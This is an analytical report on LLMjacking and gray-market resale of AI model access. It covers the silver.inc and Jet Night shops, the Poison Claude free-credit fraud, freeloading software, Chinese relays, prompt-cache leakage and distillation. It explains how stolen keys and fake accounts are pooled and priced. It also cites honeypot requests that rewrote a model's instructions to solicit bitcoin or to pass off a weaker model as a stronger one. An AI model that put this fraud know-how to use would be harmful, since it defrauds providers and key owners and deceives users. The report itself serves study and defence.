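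Device-bound sessions make a stolen session token of little use on another computer. The browser keeps a secret key on the original computer and uses it to prove to the website that the session is still on the same machine. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can do this, but each website has to add support, and Okta says it is "early days". An earlier Google defence, which encrypted the browser's stored data, worked only until infostealer developers found ways around it.

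Even with device-bound sessions, malware could send requests from the victim's own computer, but a relay would need that computer to be on and under its control for every request, which is much harder than copying a token into an account pool. Device-bound sessions also wouldn't protect ordinary API keys, which work from any machine unless their owners restrict them.

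## Silver.inc and Jet Night: shops for stolen access

A thief with working credentials can sell them outright or supply them to a shop, which keeps the credentials and sells only access to the models. Two such shops became publicly known in 2026. Silver.inc advertised a percentage discount on the usual prices, while Jet Night charged a flat monthly fee. Researchers traced silver.inc through traffic that reached decoys, but they learned about Jet Night from break-ins at real companies, so the evidence about losses is much better for Jet Night.

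### Silver.inc

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, described what happened when Pillar Security put a honeypot on the internet in December 2025. It imitated common mistakes in setting up AI systems, such as leaving a model server open to the internet without a password. They divide the operation that found it into three steps:

1. **Scan.** Automated programs looked for exposed servers, probably with help from Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index machines on the internet.
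2. **Check.** Computers linked to silver.inc tested which models a server offered and how good the answers were. This happened two to eight hours after the public scanning, on average.
3. **Sell.** Silver.inc, which called itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway", offered access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%, or a resale ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, and took cryptocurrency and PayPal.

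The evidence linking the first two steps is fairly weak. Anyone who watches Shodan for new listings will show up a few hours after a scan, even if they have no connection to the scanner. Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that silver.inc may just have been reading public results.

The scanners' targets also didn't match what the shop sold. Silver.inc advertised access to commercial providers, but open servers usually run open-weight models. An open server can supply commercial access only if it holds a working key, as some of the gateways Fishbein found did. The honeypot traffic is therefore good evidence of where the operator looked for supply, but not of where most of the shop's access came from.

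Cohen and Fogel attribute silver.inc to someone called Hecker, who also uses the names Sakuya and LiveGamer101. Their most direct evidence is the site's administration page, which displayed the text "Hiii I'm Hecker". They also found overlaps with another AI service, nexeonai.com, including shared nameservers (the machines that direct visitors to a site) and matching email settings. The shared nameservers are weak evidence of a link because they belong to Cloudflare, which assigns the same ones to many unrelated customers. The email settings could be stronger evidence if they contained something distinctive. Silver.inc's hosting company had attracted thousands of abuse reports, but this does little to identify Hecker.

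Pillar called this the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace. But the attribution is only to an alias, and Microsoft had named four people in the Storm-2139 case eleven months earlier.

The honeypot recorded 35,000 "attack sessions". Pillar gives an average of 972 a day, although the 40-day recording period that Cohen and Fogel report would make it 875. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools, which Cohen and Fogel had not linked to silver.inc. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* nevertheless associated all 35,000 sessions with the silver.inc operation.

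Decoys run by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, also recorded some of this activity. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that two internet addresses began probing the decoys on December 28, 2025, and made 80,469 sessions in eleven days. One was the address that Cohen and Fogel link to silver.inc's testing. This supports the claim that the address was probing AI servers on a large scale, but GreyNoise's researchers thought the people behind it were only doing reconnaissance.

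### How much of this was an attack?

A study by university researchers, who had no security product to sell, gives a better idea of what such traffic contains. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran four decoys for 84 days from June 29, 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. The decoys imitated Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, which doesn't ask for a password by default. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses:

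| Purpose of the request | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which models or software version the server had | 230,841 | 79% |
| Get a model to process some text | 56,063 | 19% |
| Add, copy out, create or delete a model | 3,983 | 1% |

Even the requests in the second row rarely look like real use. More than half were simple arithmetic questions, and most of the others asked the model to do things like repeat a word, say hello or identify itself. Only 51 asked for code. A thief might send simple requests like these to check that a server works before selling access to it, but so might a researcher counting exposed servers.

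Elzer and colleagues warn against treating all traffic to a public server as malicious, because Shodan, Censys and others scan the whole internet for legitimate reasons. They don't estimate what share of their own traffic was research. GreyNoise concluded that the people behind one of the two campaigns in its data were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", who look for flaws in return for rewards. Zenity Labs watched similar traffic but could not verify anyone's intent.

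Some visitors to the Danish researchers' decoys tried to install cryptocurrency miners, read stored cloud credentials, or change a model's instructions so that it would ask users for bitcoin. Others sent 172 requests telling the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models, Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM 5.2. A relay that passes off a weaker model as a better one could use such an instruction to hide the substitution, although these requests may also have been tests.

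Traffic volume is a poor measure of how many people are involved. One address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of all requests the study recorded, while the typical visitor sent two or three. Pillar's 35,000 sessions could be just as concentrated.

Those sessions are more safely treated as contacts, because in many of them the visitor may only have checked what was there. The 79% can't be applied to them directly, because Pillar counted sessions, which can each contain several requests, and its honeypot imitated a wider range of systems. The Danish decoys also had no model behind them and gave canned answers, so thieves who wanted real work done would soon have left. The study therefore probably understates how much thieves use working open servers.

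### Jet Night

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, written with Mandiant and published on November 2, 2026, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated that year at finance, retail, technology and transport companies. Companies are more likely to call in investigators after a large loss, so these cases probably aren't typical, but they involve actual bills rather than attempts on a decoy.

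Jet Night is a relay that pools stolen access, a type of service Google calls an LLM Mixer. Its unlimited plan cost about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). Google's researchers believe that Jet Night could profit at its price only by using stolen keys.

The price alone doesn't prove that the access was stolen. A reseller could split a $200 subscription among four customers at $60 each and make $40, use promotional credit, or substitute a cheaper model. Better evidence comes from Google, which found that an intruder supplied Jet Night with stolen API keys. Jet Night also announced several outages on Telegram, which Google thinks probably happened when victims discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. So at least part of Jet Night's supply was stolen, though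 it may have had other sources.

Markovic describes a second shop, newapi.pro, in another case. The intruder set up a web address that looked like it belonged to one of the victim's internal machines, and used it to route the company's model access to the shop's paying customers.

People looking for shared access can have their own accounts added to the supply. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6993 used a fake page for joining a group of AI users to trick visitors into handing over their accounts' session tokens. The same group broke into a company's cloud account and ran up more than $100,000 in charges. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) treats this as separate from the Jet Night case.

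### The bill for nearly $1 million

In the best-known incident in Google's report, an intruder made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours. Press accounts differ on how closely they tie this to Jet Night. Sugue presents the calls and a loss of almost $1 million as separate examples and doesn't name Jet Night. Markovic writes that the intruder was supplying Jet Night and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. Antipov also connects both figures with Jet Night, so the link seems sound.

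It is less certain that the whole bill built up in those eight hours. Markovic's wording suggests that it did, but Google's own summary, quoted by The Hacker News, gives $1 million only as a cumulative total and mentions a daily figure of $100,000. The daily figure would probably be much higher if one victim had lost nearly $1 million in a single day.

The cost per call is also high:

$1,000,000 ÷ 500,000 calls = $2 per call

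The requests to Permiso's decoy account in 2024 cost less than five cents each. Even at the price of Claude 3 Opus, the expensive model of that year, $2 would pay for about 133,000 tokens of input. That is roughly eight times the average prompt on the relay whose statistics Sysdig found, but coding tools that send large parts of a project with each request could use that much. Or the intruder may have kept going after the eight hours, in which case the bill covers more than the 500,000 calls. Either way, a hard spending cap would have limited the loss.

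The calls averaged more than 17 a second for up to eight hours, which is far too fast for one person typing. A busy relay or a few customers running automated agents could produce this traffic.

### Why a shop pools its keys

A pool of stolen keys keeps the shop open when an owner revokes one of them. Suppose each key independently has a 30% chance of being revoked overnight. A shop with one key has a 30% chance of having nothing to sell the next morning, but for a shop with five the chance is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

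This calculation assumes that the keys fail independently, which they often won't. If all five came from the same company, that company will probably revoke them together. Jet Night's outages suggest that it sometimes had too few keys in reserve, or relied too heavily on one or two victims.

The operator also has to keep replacing keys. For a pool of steady size,

new keys needed per day = working keys in the pool ÷ average life of a key in days

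To keep 20 keys working, a shop must find 10 new ones a day if each lasts two days, and 40 if each lasts half a day. Finding that many takes enough work to be a separate job, which may be why Google sees one group of criminals breaking in and another running the shops.

Pooling can also help hide the traffic. According to MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a reference catalogue of attacks on AI systems, commercial proxies spread requests across different accounts and cloud platforms, and the resulting mix makes malicious activity hard to detect. But a shop needs many keys to spread its requests thinly, and 500,000 calls in eight hours looks more like someone rushing to use a key before losing it.

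### Why it can offer unlimited use

A lawful reseller who pays for each token takes a risk by offering unlimited use at a flat price. A customer who pays $60 and uses $600 of inference costs the reseller $540, and flat prices tend to attract the heaviest users. Suppose *n* customers pay $60 each:

lawful reseller's monthly profit = 60*n* − cost of all tokens used − running costs

shop's monthly profit with stolen keys = 60*n* − cost of replacing keys − running costs

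Token costs don't appear in the second line because the victims pay them. The shop can therefore charge light and heavy users the same amount, and advertise an unlimited plan that a lawful reseller could not afford to offer.

Heavy use can make a key stop working, because a large bill may alert the key's owner and some accounts have limits. This still costs the shop much less than paying for the tokens would, and many providers set no limit, according to Unit 42. Customers can also bear some of the risk, since they have no service until the operator finds more keys.

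The shop may still take in little compared with what its victims lose. If Jet Night had 1,000 subscribers on the $60 plan, it would take in $60,000 a month, or about six cents for each dollar of that one victim's bill. That is still three times what TeamTNT made from each dollar of stolen cloud computing by mining Monero. According to Muncaster, Google expects cybercriminals to prioritize LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on.

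## Poison Claude: reselling free credits from fake accounts

A shop can undercut the official price without stealing anyone's key. Poison Claude, a relay that sold access to Anthropic's models in mid-2026, claimed to run on the free credits Amazon gives to new cloud customers. Jet Night lost supply when its victims noticed their bills, but fake accounts leave no customer with an unexpected bill, so only the provider can catch them.

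### What Okta saw and what the seller claimed

Okta published its investigation in August 2026. Its researchers found more than half a dozen cheap-access services through advertisements on underground forums and messaging apps. Poison Claude sold packages of tokens and monthly plans that limited the number of prompts but not their length. Buyers paid in cryptocurrency and received a key that worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

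Most of what we know about the supply comes from the seller. Poison Claude's operators wrote that they added accounts with bonus credits to a pool, sent each request through one of them, and charged "5-15% of the official per-token price". Okta confirmed that Amazon was offering such credits and called it "probable" that the operators had gained access through fraudulent registration. Kirk was less cautious in his later article for Okta, describing "armies of bots" registering accounts, but he gave no new evidence about Poison Claude. According to Okta, the operators said they bought accounts, so somebody else may have created them.

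The operators also had a reason to prefer this story, since bonus credits sound more respectable than stolen keys. Okta doesn't report testing Poison Claude's answers, and some could have come from stolen accounts or cheaper models. Amazon's rules also make it uncertain whether the free credits could pay for Claude. The promotional credit terms of AWS (2024) exclude marketplace purchases unless AWS authorises them, and AWS treats other companies' models on Bedrock as marketplace purchases. Its startup terms make an exception for these models. Okta says the new-customer credits could be applied to Bedrock, but doesn't say whether that included Claude.

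The number of customers is better evidence, because the operators probably didn't mean to publish it. A status page they had left open listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Okta doesn't know how the operators defined "active". It may just mean "not suspended", since it would be surprising if 99% of everyone who ever registered had used the service recently.

Okta also looked at Ecomagent, which had made the same mistake with its status page. The page showed fewer than 1,000 users. Ecomagent claimed to use startup credits, and a sample answer on its website carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform, which also offers Claude. But when Okta tested the service, none of the answers had that identifier. Ecomagent may have changed suppliers, or its operators may have copied the sample from elsewhere. The claim about startup credits remains unconfirmed.

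### 105,000 attempts to sign up

Okta has more direct evidence of mass registration, from an AI video company that offered free trials. The company received more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Okta's technical post dates them from June 1, 2023 to July 1, 2026, but Kirk describes a one-month period in 2026. The "2023" is almost certainly a typo for 2026, which would reconcile the two accounts. Over one month, 105,000 attempts would average about 3,500 a day, and each address would have made roughly 420 in total.

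Okta doesn't say how many attempts succeeded, or how many of the people behind them wanted to resell anything. It thinks some of these people were users in China getting around regional restrictions.

One vendor offered Okta's researchers a "created" account with the video company for $40, claiming that it would last longer than a hacked one and become a paid membership after the trial. The claim was a lie, and a large criminal forum had already banned the vendor, so the $40 price is a poor guide to what such accounts cost.

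### What a fake account is worth

A reseller can only sell the credit that an account contains:

takings per account = resale ratio × credit × share of the credit sold before the provider closes the account

AWS gives new customers $100 at sign-up and up to $100 more for trying out its services. If the operator sells all $200 at 5–15% of list price, the account brings in $10–30. Larger credits bring in much more, assuming that the operator can spend all of them on models:

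| Credit | Offered to | Takings at a ratio of 0.05 | Takings at a ratio of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | New AWS customers, at sign-up | $5 | $15 |
| $200 | New AWS customers, at most | $10 | $30 |
| $300 | New Google Cloud customers | $15 | $45 |
| $1,000 | Startups at AWS, at least | $50 | $150 |
| $100,000 | Startups at AWS or Anthropic, at most | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $350,000 | AI startups at Google, at most | $17,500 | $52,500 |

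The operator profits only if an account brings in more than it costs to obtain and run. At Poison Claude's prices, a check that adds more than $30 to the cost of each $200 account would make the business unprofitable, and a cheaper check might be enough at the lower end of the price range. The added cost includes failed attempts, so if a check costs $3 per attempt and one attempt in four succeeds, the checks cost an average of $12 per working account.

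Doubling the credit raises takings as much as doubling the resale ratio, but the credit can vary far more. The ratio can't go much above 1 while customers want a bargain, so an operator now charging 5% of list price could raise takings at most about twentyfold. The largest credit in the table is 3,500 times the smallest. Providers also set the credit, while resellers set the ratio. A reseller could respond to a $40 check by raising the price from 15% to 30% of list price, and the check would then end the business only if enough customers refused to pay more.

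A startup credit is worth so much that an operator could afford to set up a fake company, with a website and paperwork, to get one. Passing a phone check would be a trivial expense.

Because the credit is fixed, the operator also needs a steady supply of accounts. If each of Poison Claude's 872 active users consumed $200 of inference a month at list price, the service would need 872 accounts a month, or about 29 a day. At a ratio of 0.1, it would take in about $17,400 a month. The usage figure is invented for illustration. A heavy customer would soon empty a $200 account, which is why a credit reseller may limit the number of prompts, while Jet Night offered unlimited use.

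AWS (2025) already limits the credits to one account per customer, and its promotional terms void any credits that someone sells or gets by opening an account solely to claim them. AWS can also demand repayment, but that rarely helps when someone signed up under a false name. Since October 2026, AWS has not required a payment method from most new customers, though it may still ask for one to verify identity. This change probably makes fake accounts easier to open, but AWS may have added other checks that customers don't see.

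### Passkeys at sign-up

Okta proposes that AI providers require a passkey from everyone who opens an account. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key kept on the user's phone or computer, or in a password manager. Okta argues that fraudsters couldn't produce passkeys in bulk, and that requiring them would make services like Poison Claude "economically untenable". Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud campaign it tracks. It sells login systems that support passkeys, so it would benefit if providers followed this advice.

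The absence of passkeys from these campaigns is weak evidence that passkeys would prevent this fraud, because fraudsters have no reason to create them while they can sign up without them. Passkeys are also designed to show that the same user has come back, not that a new user has never had an account, and one phone can hold passkeys for many accounts. Okta doesn't estimate how much a passkey would add to the cost of a fake account, so we can't compare that with the $10–30 the account brings in. A provider could measure the added cost by buying fake accounts before and after requiring passkeys, as researchers did with phone-verified Google accounts.

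### Fraud as a marketing cost

Providers could stop credit fraud by ending free credits, but they would lose customers. In 2024, AWS let startups spend credits on models from Anthropic and other companies in order to win market share for Bedrock, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Extends Free Credits Program to Cover Additional AI Models*. Its rivals make similar offers. InfoQ (2025) listed $200 for new customers of Microsoft's Azure and $300 at Google Cloud, and Aleinikov (2026), in *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure*, found the same amounts more than a year later. If AWS alone cut its credit, some honest customers would switch to a rival, and resellers might too.

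Emily Sands, head of data and AI at the payments company Stripe, calls free computing "the new CAC", short for customer acquisition cost, which is what a company spends to win each paying customer. In Every's *‘AI & I’ with Emily Glassberg Sands*, she describes an AI company whose free trials cost it $25 each and turned only 4% of users into paying customers:

cost per paying customer = $25 ÷ 0.04 = $625

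Sands says the vast majority of the trial users were abusers. Roberts (2026) reports in *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* that after one Stripe client blocked fraudulent accounts, its conversion rate rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If the client lost no paying customers, it had blocked 22 of every 25 trials. At $25 a trial, its cost per paying customer would have fallen from $625 to $75.

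Stripe sells the tool that did the blocking, and its figures for the wider problem vary. Roberts quotes Collison, Stripe's chief executive, as saying that token thieves make up one in six new sign-ups, while Sands told Every that about 7% of sign-ups at AI companies come from people opening multiple accounts. The first figure may include other kinds of abuse. Sands also told Every that free-trial abuse had grown fourfold in six months, but told Roberts that it had "more than doubled" in six months. Lin and Wang's *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* reports a 6.2-fold rise in detections between November 2025 and February 2026. All three figures show growth, but it is hard to tell how fast.

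Lin and Wang also estimate that Stripe saved four AI businesses $4.4 million by blocking 550,000 risky trials, or $8 per trial. A provider that loses $8 to each fraudster won't want a check that drives away many honest customers. Some companies blocked virtual cards, which people can create for a single purchase, but Sands says these account for about 15% of legitimate card transactions at AI companies. Identity checks can also go wrong. In *New account* (2026), a post on AWS's support forum, a customer with more than $18 in charges already complained that Bedrock had rejected every request for over nine days while verification was still "in progress".

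The provider may therefore tolerate some fraud as a cost of winning customers. How much it should tolerate depends on what those customers later spend.

### Free access without a credit

Poison Claude used credits meant for future paying customers, but many AI products are always free. In November 2026, Hou and colleagues published a study of what they call LLM service freeloading, in which software turns the free access inside a website or app into an API that other programs can use. They searched GitHub for such software, used an AI coding agent to trace where each program sent its requests, and manually checked every project they included.

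The study found 513 projects with 1,588 inference paths, or routes that carry a request to a model and return the answer, to 64 services. More than half of the projects used the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen or ChatGPT. Only 49 projects supported a service that gave promotional credits, so the study is better evidence about free products in general than about Poison Claude's method.

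Of the 513 repositories, 93% were created in 2026. This suggests rapid growth, but the search would have missed older projects that GitHub or their owners had deleted. Many of the new ones see little use. The median project had one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark). Of the 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of creation, 110 had no further changes.

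On 304 paths (19.1%), the software could choose or rotate among several accounts, which let it draw on more than one free allowance. Whether anyone used it this way depends on how many accounts they gave it. Hou and colleagues cite one company, Kilo Code, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits and then resold the access.

Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one practice involved in freeloading. But only 35 restricted opening extra accounts or repeatedly claiming free allowances, which credit fraud depends on. Such terms let a provider close an offending account, but only after the harder step of finding it.

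Some freeloading needs no account, so requiring a passkey at sign-up can't stop it. One program Hou and colleagues examined used the free access ChatGPT gives visitors who haven't logged in. Another project, Chipotlai Max, turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot into a coding assistant. Its creator presented it as a prank, according to Gizmodo, but also invited people to help do the same with chatbots from Home Depot, Target and Starbucks.

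Vercel, a web-hosting company, had a similar problem in April 2026, when bots flooded the chatbot on its documentation site. At the peak rate of 1,300 requests a minute, the model would have cost Vercel more than $10,000 a day. Vercel sells a tool that checks every request, and it argues that providers should do this because an attacker could otherwise pass one check and then make thousands of calls.

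The argument is strongest for chatbots like Vercel's, which set no fixed limit on how much a visitor can use. It is weaker for an account with $200 of credit, because the operator must pass the sign-up check again each time the credit runs out.

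## China's relay market for American models

Relays in China, where people call them transfer stations, serve a much larger market than Poison Claude did, because the makers of Claude and ChatGPT don't allow anyone in the country to use their models. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published in October 2026, describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models. According to 안 (Ahn, 2026), in the ZDNet Korea column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, The Information put the number of resellers in China in the thousands or tens of thousands, a range so wide that it is closer to a guess than a count.

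### From account merchants to Taobao

The fullest description of the trade is Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in May 2026. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on desk research, public discussions and informal conversations. She found professors, students, hobbyists, programmers and companies among the buyers, most of whom seem to want the models for ordinary work. No published survey shows how many buyers are of each kind.

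Account merchants are at the top of the supply chain. They register accounts in bulk or buy them. Separate businesses rent out foreign phone numbers, supply payment cards that work abroad, or get accounts through identity checks. Relay operators pool the accounts and sell access to them. Some of their customers are shops on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, which repackage the access for individuals. Buyers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and they don't need a foreign card or a way around China's internet controls.

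Qian writes that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found that many operators run both the account pool and the relay. The two descriptions could both be right, since an operator who runs both still depends on someone else for phone numbers and cards.

Starting a relay takes little money or skill. One operator estimated the cost at 2,000–5,000 yuan (roughly $300–700) in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, a 2026 article in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊). Free software handles forwarding, customer accounts and billing. The article also mentions a factory worker who followed a tutorial and ended up taking in thousands of yuan a day from customers.

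### Where the discount comes from

Relays usually charge about one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, according to Qian. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a resale ratio of about 0.14. Lenhard, who tracked 49 relays for the company Vectoral, found median discounts of 94–98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. (Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but it is really 0.13 yuan spent per dollar of usage.)

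Several explanations for these prices circulate, and the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Source of the discount | Who bears the cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing one flat-rate subscription among many people | The provider | Operators describe doing it |
| Pooling free credits from many accounts | The provider | Several accounts from inside the trade |
| Reselling corporate discounts or an employer's access | The provider or the employer | Accounts from inside the trade, no totals |
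| Using stolen cards and API keys | Card and key owners, or the provider | Anthropic reports both, but the share is unknown |
| Answering with a cheaper model | The buyer | Outside tests, which can't prove intent |
| Selling customers' prompts and the answers | The buyer | Anthropic reports purchases by one AI company; the effect on prices is inferred |
| Spending investors' money to attract users | The investors | Statements by the companies' founders |

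Sharing a subscription is the best documented method that needs no theft. A Claude Max plan costs $200 a month but allows usage that would cost far more if the customer paid by the token. The lowest resale ratio at which an operator can break even is

break-even ratio = price of the plan ÷ list value of the usage sold before a ban

Suppose the plan allows $4,000 of usage a month, spread evenly over the days. If the account lasts the month and the operator sells all the usage, the ratio is 0.05. If Anthropic bans the account after 15 days without a refund, the ratio is 0.1, and if the ban comes after three days, it is 0.5.

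The $4,000 is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a 90% discount doesn't prove the access was stolen. An operator whom China News Weekly calls Mo Li applied a stricter rule of thumb, that anyone whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is mostly using illicit supply. At a ratio of 0.02, the ratio of the cheapest relay in Lenhard's ranking, a seller would lose money on these assumptions even if the subscription lasted all month. Such a seller needs a cheaper source of access or has to give the customer less than advertised.

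Stolen credentials may be one source of the relays' access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes relays that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and often use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much of the relays' supply comes from this, and Qian couldn't either.

Some access is cheap because the relay's owner subsidizes it as a promotion. Justin Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, launched a relay on May 1, 2026 and said he was spending at least 100,000 yuan a day on subsidies, according to *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, an article by the Chinese business outlet Tech Planet (Tech星球). He claimed more than 1.7 million registered users within a week, though many of them may have come only for the free tokens.

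### A price war and an arrest

By June 2026, it seemed to have become harder to make money from relays, and one operator had closed after a week. Mo Li said that relays that stayed out of the price war got no customers, and that some competitors charged a ratio of 0.03. An industry source told Tech Planet that most of the big earnings had been made at least three months earlier. Margins had exceeded 50%, but relays that bought through legitimate channels could now expect about 30%.

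Tech Planet illustrates the earlier profits with a hypothetical operator who has 100 Claude Max accounts, each shared by 20 people who each pay $50 a month. The customers pay $100,000 a month and the accounts cost $20,000, which leaves $80,000 before the cost of replacing banned accounts. Operators also profited because most customers who bought a 199-yuan package never used all of it. Some operators made much of their money by teaching other people to open relays.

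Sellers with dubious supply could still profit. Tech Planet found a relay charging 0.18 yuan per dollar of usage, a ratio of about 0.026. It charged 36 yuan for tokens its supplier sold for 10, a margin of more than 70%. If buyers choose by price and can't easily tell real Claude from an imitation, competition will hurt honest resellers most, much as Herley and Florêncio predicted for stolen cards.

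The threat of prosecution may have discouraged operators more than low margins did. In May, a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining model access. He was out on bail and expected a conviction. He also said that his relay had made no money and that he couldn't refund his customers. *AI中转站的生死一梦*, an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, puts the relay's turnover at 3,000 yuan in its first month and more than 50,000 in its third, which is consistent with his claim that it made no profit.

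At least one other operator closed immediately, according to China News Weekly. A supplier also began to demand business licences from its resellers, and only companies with registered capital of at least a million yuan can get one. That is at least 200 times Mo Li's estimate of the cost of opening a relay. These are anecdotes, and nobody has counted how many relays closed. But 37 days in detention disrupts a seller's business for longer than a banned account, which the seller can replace within a day.

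### What happens to the prompts

A relay can keep everything that passes through it. In coding work, this includes the customer's code, the model's attempts to fix it, and often some sign of which attempt worked. An AI company could use such records to train its own model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access was only a way to attract customers and that the real profit came from selling the records, but she could not verify this in May.

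Anthropic's September report gives better evidence that some sales happen. It says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. The intermediaries through which people had reached Claude had recorded the conversations. The report doesn't give a price or a volume, or say how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

It is still unclear how many relays sell their records. A partner in a website that tests relays told Tech Planet that buyers had approached many operators, but that most kept no records because they knew selling them was illegal. Operators have an obvious reason to say this even if it is false. Even a small income from records could matter. A relay that pays five cents for a dollar's worth of usage and charges customers three cents could break even by earning two cents from the records.

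Customers may also be able to see one another's files. One person told Tech Planet that a model accessed through a shared account could produce files that other users had uploaded.

A less obvious leak comes from prompt caching. When many requests begin with the same long text, a provider can save its work on that text, reuse it, and charge less. The provider normally keeps each customer's cache separate and reports how much of a request came from the cache. But if a relay sends all its customers' requests through one key, they can share a cache without knowing it.

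In August 2026, Sun and colleagues used pairs of accounts they controlled to test whether one account could detect that another had already sent the same text. When the second account sent the same long random text as the first, the provider reported that it had reused saved work, which revealed to the second account that someone else had already sent that text. An unrelated text produced no such report. The result was the same for all five relay programs the researchers ran, with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

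Someone could use this to find out whether another customer was working with a particular document, but only if they already had an exact copy. Recovering unknown text, such as a stranger's code, is much harder. On one live service the researchers recovered eight words in a row, but they had planted the text themselves and each word was one of only four possibilities.

Sun and colleagues also found shared caches for 12 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter, a lawful American relay. Adding keys to a pool doesn't necessarily help, because three of the five programs choose a key afresh for each request, which spreads each customer's text over more caches. A relay could keep its customers' private text separate at an estimated extra cost of 1.7–2.5%, but operators in a price war have little reason to pay for a protection that customers can't see.

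### Distillation as a source of demand

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects when a competitor does it to Claude without permission, and Chinese companies can't buy that permission because Anthropic doesn't sell to them.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report named seven Chinese companies and gave volumes for five:

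| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly sent some of their own customers' questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Those customers thought they were using a Chinese model. Anthropic also says that MiniMax ran a relay through a shell company. The relay sold access only to American models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran it to collect conversations.

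Outsiders can't check most of these attributions because they depend on Anthropic's account data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Just Security notes that OpenAI and Google had reported similar activity by February, so the general claim doesn't rest on Anthropic alone. Ahn, who repeats Anthropic's claims, discloses that he helps MiniMax enter the Korean market. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common technique that American companies also use. This reply doesn't address the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

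Large AI companies probably use relays because they need someone to supply accounts, not because relays are cheaper. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have a list value of about $7.5 million at five cents each, which is about what requests to Permiso's decoy account cost. Alibaba could afford that even if the true cost were several times higher. A student who pays a relay a few yuan may care much more about the discount.

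The same suppliers seem to serve both ordinary buyers and distillers. In February, Anthropic described one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, it reported that some accounts used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Ordinary buyers therefore help to hide distillers' traffic and share the cost of the accounts.

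This doesn't tell us what share of the whole market is distillation. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who called it a "multi-billion RMB industry chain" but gave no evidence. Willison (2026), in *26th July 2026*, points out that Lenhard's principal source was a single forum thread.

### What the access limits changed

Anthropic has made access from China steadily harder. People opening accounts need a phone number from a supported country, a foreign card and a matching billing address. Since September 5, 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies more than half owned by firms based in places such as China, wherever the companies themselves operate. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country, can now trigger this check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

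There is little sign that these measures made relays expensive. Qian's figure of one yuan per dollar comes from the month after the identity checks began, and the price war followed in June. Nobody seems to have published a series of prices from before April, so prices might have fallen further without the checks. Operators may also have passed on higher costs by substituting cheaper models, which would raise the price of genuine Claude without changing the advertised price.

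By a rough calculation, an identity check might not affect prices much. Qian mentions an earlier black market where iris scans, collected from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, sold for less than $30 each. If getting a Claude account through its identity check cost $30, that would add less than 0.01 to the break-even ratio on a subscription that supplies $4,000 of usage. But if every new account had to pass, the $30 would make Anthropic's $5 credit for new accounts worthless to resellers. Only selected users face the check, so some operators can still collect these credits without paying to pass it.

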